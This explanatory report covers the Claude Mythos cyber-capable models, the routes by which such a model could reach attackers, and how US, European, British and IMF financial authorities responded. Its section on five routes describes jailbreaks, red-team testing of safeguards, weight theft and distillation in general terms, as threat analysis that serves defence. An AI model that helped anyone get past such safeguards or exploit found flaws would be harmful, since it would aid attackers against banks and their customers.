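# Official warnings about powerful AI models falling into the wrong hands, and how governments responded

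## The Mythos models and the ways a model can reach the wrong hands

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic kept it from the public and let a limited number of organisations use it to look for weaknesses in important software. Over the following months, finance ministries, central banks and the International Monetary Fund warned of what could happen if criminals or hostile states got hold of such a model. The US government issued an executive order and an export control order, AI companies made pledges, and members of Congress introduced bills. Whether the warnings were well founded depends on how capable the model is and how an outsider could gain access to it.

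### What Anthropic announced

Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specially for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's skill at breaking software came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised.

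Anthropic's main claim about the model, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that its staff had used it for a few weeks and found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Zero-days are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so no patch exists and even careful users are exposed. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code and test its own guesses. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times, though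 Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into an attack.

To attack through a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine, steal from it or take it over. Mythos Preview differed most sharply from earlier models in its ability to write exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for those flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They reran the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a serious flaw in the evening and found a complete exploit the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that this ability, together with the model's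 ability to join partial exploits into a complete attack, worried them most and was a main reason for holding the model back.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let others confirm later which findings it had at the time. It also hired security contractors to review a sample of 198 reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model had. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws partly depends on that sample being representative of the rest.

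Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and planned to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Organisations like these, which may use a restricted model before the public or instead of it, are called trusted partners. Carlini and colleagues argued that tools of this kind end up helping defenders more than attackers, as happened with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to see what breaks. But they conceded that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers released models carelessly.

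The restriction was Anthropic's own choice. Anthropic stated in the model's system card, the technical document a developer publishes about a new model, that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

Glasswing partners got remote access to the model, which means they send requests to it while it stays on the computers of Anthropic or a cloud company (Amazon, Google or Microsoft). They did not receive its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Remote access keeps the developer between the user and the model, where it can apply most of its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with forbidden tasks. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others are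 classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of tasks.

### What the British government's testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds. In the first, "capture the flag", the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

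These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of the ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps with the same number of attempts and token budget. Performance was still rising when the budget ran out, so AISI expected larger budgets to produce better results.

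Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later snapshot of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

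Both simulations were easier to attack than a real target. The attacker started inside the network, which had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank presumably has security staff, monitoring tools and alarms, so the result is a poor guide to the institutions that finance ministries worried about most, but is more relevant to small firms without these protections.

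### Whether the jump was as large as Anthropic said

Some security specialists thought that Anthropic had oversold the model. The research group Epoch AI gathered their arguments and the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A startup, AISLE, reported that even small models which anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, one minor flaw and four false alarms, and their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The most striking statistic is the rise in serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered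 up to $100 million of free use for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

Epoch AI responded by looking separately at how well the models write exploits and find flaws. For writing exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. The margin of error for Mythos Preview is wide, at three to thirteen months, but even three months would be a real lead. The two models had appeared tied partly because some tests used an early checkpoint, and partly because some benchmarks were so easy that both scored near the top. On finding flaws, Epoch AI agreed with much of the sceptics' case. Earlier models were already good at it, and Mythos Preview's gain probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which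 flaws were serious, which still saves a good deal of human labour.

So the sceptics have a point about discovery, but their case on exploitation is much weaker. Exploitation was the main worry behind the restriction, so their criticism undermines some of the publicity more than it undermines the decision. The comparison with GPT-5.5 raises a separate question about how much restricting one model helps when a rival is a few months behind.

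### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards were good enough. On 9 June 2026 it launched one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

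Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to use its answers to copy the model. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and said they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. On hacking tasks, the public therefore gets roughly the capability of Opus 4.8, while trusted partners using Mythos 5 get the full model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 is only modestly better at these tasks than Mythos Preview was.

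Anthropic suspended access to both later in June, under the export control order, and then restored it. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into a wider programme with three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for. Anthropic kept the same division for the newest versions, released on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Five routes to the wrong hands

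A model like this can reach the wrong people in five ways, which differ most in how much control the developer keeps afterwards.

| Route | What the attacker ends up with | Can the developer still cut access off? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | A complete copy of the model | No |
| Unauthorised remote access | Use of the model on someone else's computers | Yes, once it notices |
| Jailbreak misuse | Help that the safeguards should have blocked | Yes, by closing the account or mending the safeguard |
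| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | It can stop further copying, but cannot reach the copy |
| Catching up | Another developer's model of similar ability | No, the model was never its own |

Weight theft is the worst case for the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes what a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights, and a theft would have much the same effect. The developer can no longer watch how people use that copy, ban anyone or withdraw it. Classifiers are separate programs, so a thief can run the model without them, and refusals trained into the weights are often easy to undo. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a thief who took the public model would have the restricted one as well. The thief would still need enough specialised hardware to run it, which is a smaller obstacle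 for a government than for a petty criminal.

An intruder with unauthorised remote access uses a model without taking its weights, getting in through a stolen login or a careless contractor, for example. More than 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview at launch, through Anthropic's own service or those of three cloud companies, so the restriction was only as strong as the weakest of their security arrangements. Unauthorised users did reach the model that April. An intruder who gets into Mythos 5 faces no cyber safeguards, because Anthropic has lifted them for legitimate customers. Anthropic can revoke the login, but any exploit the intruder already has remains usable until someone patches the flaw.

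An attacker with a legitimate account, perhaps an ordinary Fable subscription, can misuse a model without breaking in, by using a jailbreak to get past its safeguards. Before launch, Anthropic paid outside hackers to try this, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can spot them before anyone uses them at scale. Partly for that purpose, it now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. A dishonest employee of a trusted partner would not need a jailbreak to use the models for hacking, and the main protections against such a person are the vetting of partners and the stored records.

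Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to do this with Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It can close the accounts involved, and Fable 5 passes suspected attempts to Opus 4.8, so the copier has to train on a weaker model's outputs. Once the new model exists, its owner decides who may use it and whether it has any safeguards.

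Other developers can catch up without wronging the first one. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A rival company that keeps its weights private can at least screen and ban its users, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

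A delay of some months before open-weight models catch up with Mythos is worth having if defenders use it to patch, and in April nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still open. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an article in the security newsletter Risky Business News, therefore goes too far, but the delay is short. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had written working exploits for flaws in six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

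## Finance ministries and central banks warn the banks

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the two most senior financial officials in the United States met the heads of the country's largest banks to discuss it. Within about ten days, officials in Canada, Britain and the euro area were discussing the same model. In April they mostly issued warnings. Over the following months some supervisors made demands of banks, and how much they demanded varied considerably by country.

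### The meeting of 7 April

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, met the executives at Treasury headquarters in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported the meeting two days later, citing unnamed sources. The sources said the chief executives invited included Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon could not attend, but his bank, JPMorganChase, was already a Glasswing partner. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at any one of them could damage the wider financial system.

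The same people said Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Reuters heard much the same from its own unnamed sources. Neither account mentions a deadline, a written instruction or a particular security measure, so the request seems to have been general. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the financial system as a whole. They did not connect the meeting with the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which was then in court challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

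Officials have said less on the record. Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said the bankers were in town anyway and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with them. He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which gives the government a larger role in the restriction than Anthropic's own account does. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* includes a statement from a Treasury spokesman, who mentioned a White House task force on AI security and further meetings the Treasury was planning with regulators and institutions, but did not describe this one. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

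Bessent played the meeting down. When an interviewer suggested on 13 April that he had brought the bankers in to sound the alarm, he answered, "It wasn't really to sound the alarm, it got overdramatized," according to the transcript in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026). He said it was convenient to bring the chief executives in because they happened to be in Washington. The unnamed sources also say that many of them were already there for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks, and that the invitations went out at short notice during their visit. The accounts differ more in tone than in fact. Later in the interview, Bessent himself said that both the probability and the severity of cybersecurity risk had got worse.

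Neither Hassett nor Bessent named Mythos as the subject in those remarks, but Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, did on 27 April. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she told bankers and regulators that Bessent and Powell had convened the largest banks to discuss the model and what it meant for cybersecurity.

Bowman was speaking at one of a series of Treasury roundtables, which brought together banks, insurers, asset managers, technology firms and regulators, according to the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). She promised regular contact with banks and a review of how the Federal Reserve supervises them, but announced no new duty to defend against AI-assisted attacks. Ten days earlier, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators had narrowed their guidance on how banks should check the models they use, so that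 it no longer covered generative AI. The change did not release banks from guarding against hackers, because the guidance concerned only their own use of models. Pape's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026) reports that US regulators had still set no formal expectations on the new threat at the end of May. Bessent worked on policy towards the AI developers. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* describes him spending the months after April steering the administration away from a hands-off approach and helping to shape an executive order.

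### The spring meetings in Washington

The week after the Treasury meeting, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the talk, according to a Financial Times story that The Irish Times ran as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

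Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), called Anthropic "a good example of a responsible company", one that had seen how useful its model could be. But she added that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad", and she did not think any governance framework existed to deal with that risk. Banks could not supply one, because they can strengthen their own defences but have no say over who gets a model or how well its developer guards it.

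Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies. He called Mythos a very serious challenge and wanted global regulators to assess the threat quickly. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". He was undecided about rules for AI companies, saying that regulators could aim at the wrong thing or distort the technology if they moved too early, but could lose control of it if they waited too long.

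Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, expected the subject to be essential to the international agenda for months, and the IMF itself argued that a cyberattack could grow into a financial crisis. Some officials called for a coordinated international response, but others doubted that governments could manage one while they disagreed about so much else. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said that his agency was still working out how to respond. He added that European regulators had already worked on cyber threats for years and that his agency now had the power to supervise banks' key IT suppliers.

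A few authorities had already begun making enquiries. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April and discussed Anthropic's model, a ministry spokesperson told Reuters. Later that month, Verena Ross, who chairs the European Securities and Markets Authority, said the regulator was contacting the firms it supervises to check their defences, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe's Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026).

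### What supervisors in Europe asked of banks

The ECB, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, made the most specific demands. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, explained the reasoning on 13 May in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026). Banks normally patch the worst flaws first and leave minor ones for a later round of updates. Elderson told them to start treating flaws they had considered minor as urgent, because Mythos can combine several of them into one serious attack. Mythos can also work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs and turn that flaw into an attack within hours, so each published fix helps attackers target banks that have not yet installed it.

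The ECB called its banks together in the last week of May to discuss the subject. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the chief executive of every large bank it supervises. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with concrete measures, resources, deadlines and the people responsible. Banks were to start with internet-facing systems, including software from outside suppliers, then patch faster, monitor their networks more closely and check whether their IT suppliers could keep up. In the longer term, Buch wanted them to replace outdated systems and rehearse for zero-day attacks and the loss of a cloud provider. To give banks' IT staff time for this work, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

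Buch based her request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has required financial firms to manage IT risks since 2025. Her letter made no new law. In his May interview, Elderson had acknowledged banks' complaint that supervisors sometimes seem to treat the ECB's guides as legally binding in their decisions, though they are not. Buch's letter probably has at least as much force as those guides, because it sets a deadline and the supervisor will go through the plan with the bank afterwards.

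On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a formal warning. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot give banks orders. Its board had raised its rating of the risk of a system-wide cyber incident from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

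The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains how a rise in discovered flaws could become a systemic problem. Someone who discovers a flaw usually gives the software's maker a set period, often 90 days, to fix it before making the flaw public. Banks then test the patch before installing it, because a bad one can bring down a critical system. This process works as long as serious flaws turn up rarely. If models find many at once, a bank has to choose between leaving some unpatched and cutting the tests short, which risks an outage. Meanwhile, attackers who used to need days or weeks to write an exploit may need only minutes or hours. Because banks share a lot of software and many suppliers, many of them could face that choice at the same time. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages in 2024, crashing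 Windows computers at firms in many industries, including finance.

The ESRB also thought malicious actors would probably get comparable models eventually, "whether through leaks, theft, independent development, or open access". On that view, Anthropic's restriction only delays them, and what banks do in the meantime matters most. The ESRB expected the models to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term, and the gains to defence to arrive over a few years.

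The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, backed the warning and began working with national regulators on common expectations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported that in August they issued a joint statement calling on firms and supervisors to act quickly.

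### Britain and the international bodies

British authorities were slower to ask for anything new. In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement. They judged that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed. They asked boards to understand the risk, pay for better defences and prepare to fix large numbers of flaws, but said they were not introducing new expectations.

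By July the warnings were stronger. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* quotes the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, as seeing "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" from cyber and operational weaknesses. The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), told its members about a consultation on cyber and IT risk management that the Bank was about to open. The consultation could lead to rules, which the May statement could not.

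In April, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden had described testing whether AI might lead traders to "herd", so that many of them sell at once and deepen a crash. A test of AI-assisted hacking is due in 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will add the threat to its operational resilience stress test, which looks at how firms would cope with a serious cyber incident and the resulting disruption to their services. The better-known stress tests measure whether a bank has enough capital to absorb losses, but capital would be little help if the bank's computers stopped working. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise responding to several cyber incidents at once.

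The British government was also slow to use its "critical third parties" regime, which lets regulators oversee companies that much of the financial system depends on. In April, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring the major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026.

Among the international bodies, the Financial Stability Board did the most in public, though mainly through statements by its chair, Bailey. Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026) reports that he wrote to G20 finance officials at the end of August that frontier models could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale. Bowman, who chairs one of the board's committees, was preparing a report on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and expected a draft in the third quarter. She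 had made the report a priority when she took the post, and it is mainly about using AI well, so it addresses only part of the concern about Mythos.

Buch told bank chiefs that the ECB was also pressing for coordination in the G7 and in the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. She named no joint measure resulting from this. She attached a reading list of guidance from other bodies, including an advisory on frontier models from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and similar advice from the Australian, British and Canadian governments. Most of it comes from cybersecurity agencies and was written for organisations of every kind.

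### Defending against a model they could not test

Elderson complained in May that euro area banks had no access to Mythos because Anthropic had given it only to a limited number of organisations in the United States. This was not quite right, since the British government's testers had used it in April. During the spring meetings, the heads of Morgan Stanley and BNY said their banks were trying out the model, and Dimon said it "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". By mid-May, large US banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Executives at a big European bank and at a large European company that runs financial infrastructure told the Financial Times that they had not yet been able to do the same. Bowman said that American banks of all sizes had also raised concerns about access.

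A bank without Mythos was at little disadvantage on common software, because when a Glasswing partner repairs an operating system or a browser, every customer gets the patch. But nobody outside a bank is going to search the programs it wrote for itself or the way it has connected its systems, and a bank with Mythos could now examine both. Most European regulators, meanwhile, could not measure the threat themselves, so they had to rely on Anthropic's claims and other people's tests while deciding how hard to push their banks.

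"Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Elderson said, and he told banks to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had. He also suggested that they watch what the banks with Mythos were choosing to fix. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) points out that DORA requires a bank to manage the risk but does not entitle it to any particular tool. By 22 May the EU was negotiating with Anthropic over access, but on 8 July euro area banks still could not use the restricted versions, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026).

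The ESRB took up the complaint and called for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate access to new frontier models. It warned that giving access to only certain institutions or countries would split the single market in finance. It also urged the EU to build up its own expertise so as to depend less on foreign developers, but none of these recommendations were binding on American companies.

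There is a reasonable case against opening access quickly, because every organisation with a login is another place where an intruder might get in. A regulator that wants to keep the model out of the wrong hands and also wants its own banks to have it has conflicting goals, at least until the developer can vet and monitor a much larger group.

Other developers narrowed the gap between banks with and without Mythos before any official did. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey told the chair of the Treasury Committee that Mythos had been the first model with this level of cyber ability but was no longer the only one, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Bank also set up a forum for sharing information about frontier AI. One of its papers, *Frontier AI*, covers the practical use of such models in cyber defence. Anthropic's wider access programme followed in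 October. By autumn, a bank without Mythos was therefore less badly placed than in April, though attackers were also gaining from the spread of capable models.

### The case that officials overreacted

Some of the calmest statements came from people in finance. Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that on 22 April a group of major institutions, convened by the Bank of England and including it, announced that the sector was "prepared" for what frontier AI might bring. The European banker who was waiting to see Mythos thought it was too early to know whether Anthropic's claims were true.

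Elderson himself gave the best evidence for calm. He said in June that banks are attacked every day, but that no attack has yet threatened the survival of a major bank or set off a wider crisis (Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*). One of the more alarming cases was a ransomware attack in 2023 on the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the largest bank in the world by assets. The attack disrupted trading in US government bonds, and the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations, but it survived. In 2024 the ECB tested 109 banks against a severe cyberattack and found that they had frameworks for responding and recovering. The banks have since dealt with almost three-quarters of the shortcomings the test found.

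The recommended measures were arguably ordinary. A week after the Treasury meeting, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent its clients a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), advising them to patch faster, vet their software suppliers, limit who can reach which systems and get better at spotting intruders. The firm acknowledged that none of this was new. Buch likewise wrote that the models do not introduce entirely new risks.

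Officials also sometimes claimed more than the tests had shown. The ESRB wrote that frontier models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. AISI had seen models do this only in undefended simulated networks, which are a poor guide to how an attack on a large bank would go.

Elderson replied that banks have a good record because they have made themselves hard to attack, so many criminals go after easier targets, but that this may not last. If a model supplies the expertise and does the slow work, attacking a bank becomes easier and past experience becomes a poor guide. This argument is stronger than the ESRB's claim because it requires only that a model help skilled criminals do more with the same effort, not that it beat a bank's defences alone. Banks also depend on telephone networks, power companies and cloud providers, and an attack on any of these could stop a bank from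 operating however good its own security is.

The evidence on the banks' defences is mixed and does not justify complacency. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB, in its latest annual review, found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The scores matter more than the 92%, because supervisors who look hard usually find something. They are consistent with the many weaknesses that Mythos found at American banks, although nobody has published how serious those were. British firms were described as "prepared" in April, but in July the Bank's own committee judged that the risk had grown significantly, so their preparations may no longer have been enough.

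The sceptics are right that the first news reports made the Treasury meeting sound more dramatic than the request to the banks, and that nobody had shown that Mythos could break into a well-run bank. Supervisors then asked for modest measures, most of which would be worth taking even if Mythos had never existed. The main danger in their advice is haste, because a bank that patches everything at once may cause the outage it is trying to prevent. It is too early to tell whether banks have become harder to attack. On 7 December Buch said that the ECB was still reviewing the action plans and would share its findings with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*.

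## The IMF's case that a cyberattack could become a financial crisis

Supervisors asked each bank to patch faster, watch its network and check its suppliers. The IMF, which lends to governments in difficulty and reviews its members' economies and financial systems, worried more about an attack that stops many banks at once, with effects that then spread through the markets. It cannot give orders to banks or AI companies, so its influence depends on persuading the finance ministries and supervisors that can. There is fairly good evidence that one software flaw can disrupt many institutions, but the IMF's argument that this disruption could become a financial crisis is mostly inference.

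### Georgieva's warnings and her staff's papers

On 12 April, five days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned on CBS's *Face the Nation* that the international monetary system was unprepared for the cyber threats AI was creating. The OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the risk as a "hazard" because no harm had yet occurred.

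Her staff explained the reasoning on 7 May in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), a short IMF article by Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar. A longer version by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), followed in June with added data and seven recommendations. The June paper carries a notice that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF.

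Georgieva spoke again in June, when she presented the IMF's yearly assessment of the euro area economy in Brussels. She told journalists that in the wrong hands, the abilities of a model like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Her staff had written, much more mildly, of a "potential macro-financial shock", and neither of their papers shows that a model could destroy the financial system. She also said that Mythos was "just the beginning" and that more models like it would come, which is a more defensible claim.

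The IMF had sounded calmer eighteen months before Mythos. Its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) listed cyberattacks and dependence on a few AI suppliers among the new risks that AI might bring, but IMF staff thought existing rules dealt with many of the risks on the list. The 2026 papers do not abandon that view. Adrian and colleagues still consider most existing countermeasures useful if authorities scale them up, though they do not rule out a more fundamental overhaul in the medium term.

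### From a software flaw to a fire sale

The IMF's argument starts from the technology that banks share. Banks run the same operating systems and open-source code, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and send payments over the same networks. A flaw in any of these therefore usually affects many banks.

In the past, attackers could rarely take full advantage of this. Finding a serious flaw and writing an exploit took scarce expertise, and someone had to direct every break-in, so a gang that knew of a flaw in common software still had to choose its victims. Adrian and colleagues argue that frontier models are removing these limits. A model can search for flaws, write the exploits and carry out much of an attack with little supervision, and it can work on many targets in parallel. Banks cannot speed up as easily, because they still have to test each patch. Adrian and colleagues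 stress that the attacks are not new, but they expect them to come faster, more often and in more places at once.

The May article named three features that make this a problem for the whole financial system. SecurityWorldMarket's *IMF warns AI fuels security risks in financial sector* (2026) summarises them as systemic risk, risk that cuts across sectors using the same infrastructure, and concentrated risk that spreads through many institutions. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* reports that finance shares its "digital foundations" with energy, telecommunications and public services. The flaw that stops a bank's computers might therefore also cut off its power or telephone lines.

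Relying on the same provider is a separate problem from running the same software. Twenty banks that run the same program on their own machines can each install the patch, but if they all rent their machines from one cloud company and it goes down, they can only wait, or switch to a backup if they have one. Adrian and colleagues add that neither the banks nor their supervisors fully know where these dependencies are.

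The rest of the IMF's argument is about how an attack on some banks could harm other institutions. If a bank cannot send payments, other banks and companies go without cash they were counting on that day, and they may hold back their own payments, borrow, or sell assets. Customers do not know which banks the attackers have reached or whether the records of their balances are still correct, so some will move their money out of healthy banks. A bank can then face a liquidity strain, in which it runs short of cash even though its loans and bonds are sound, because it cannot sell them quickly enough at a fair price. If many institutions are forced to sell the same bonds at once, which economists call a fire sale, the price falls and everyone else who holds those bonds makes a loss, including firms that were not attacked.

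Fraud could make each of these steps worse. Adrian and colleagues point out that AI can also mass-produce convincing fake voices, videos and news reports. A false report that a bank is insolvent would do more damage on a day when the bank's website really is down.

### Twenty banks and one flaw

An invented example shows why shared software matters so much to the argument. Suppose twenty banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. The expected number of outages is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year, or two every five years. That figure is the same whatever causes the outages, but the chance of many banks having outages at once depends heavily on the cause.

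Suppose each of twenty banks has a 2% chance of an outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is about 1.6 in a trillion. If every outage comes from one flaw in software that all the banks use, all twenty go down together, and the chance of that is 2% a year.

Real banks are somewhere in between. Suppose a shared flaw has only a 0.1% chance each year of stopping all twenty, and each bank's separate problems account for the rest of its 2% risk.

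| | Separate causes only | One shared flaw only | Mostly separate, 0.1% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outages a year | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a year with no outage | 67% | 98% | 68% |
| Chance that ten or more banks have an outage in a year | 1.6 in a trillion | 2% | 0.1% |

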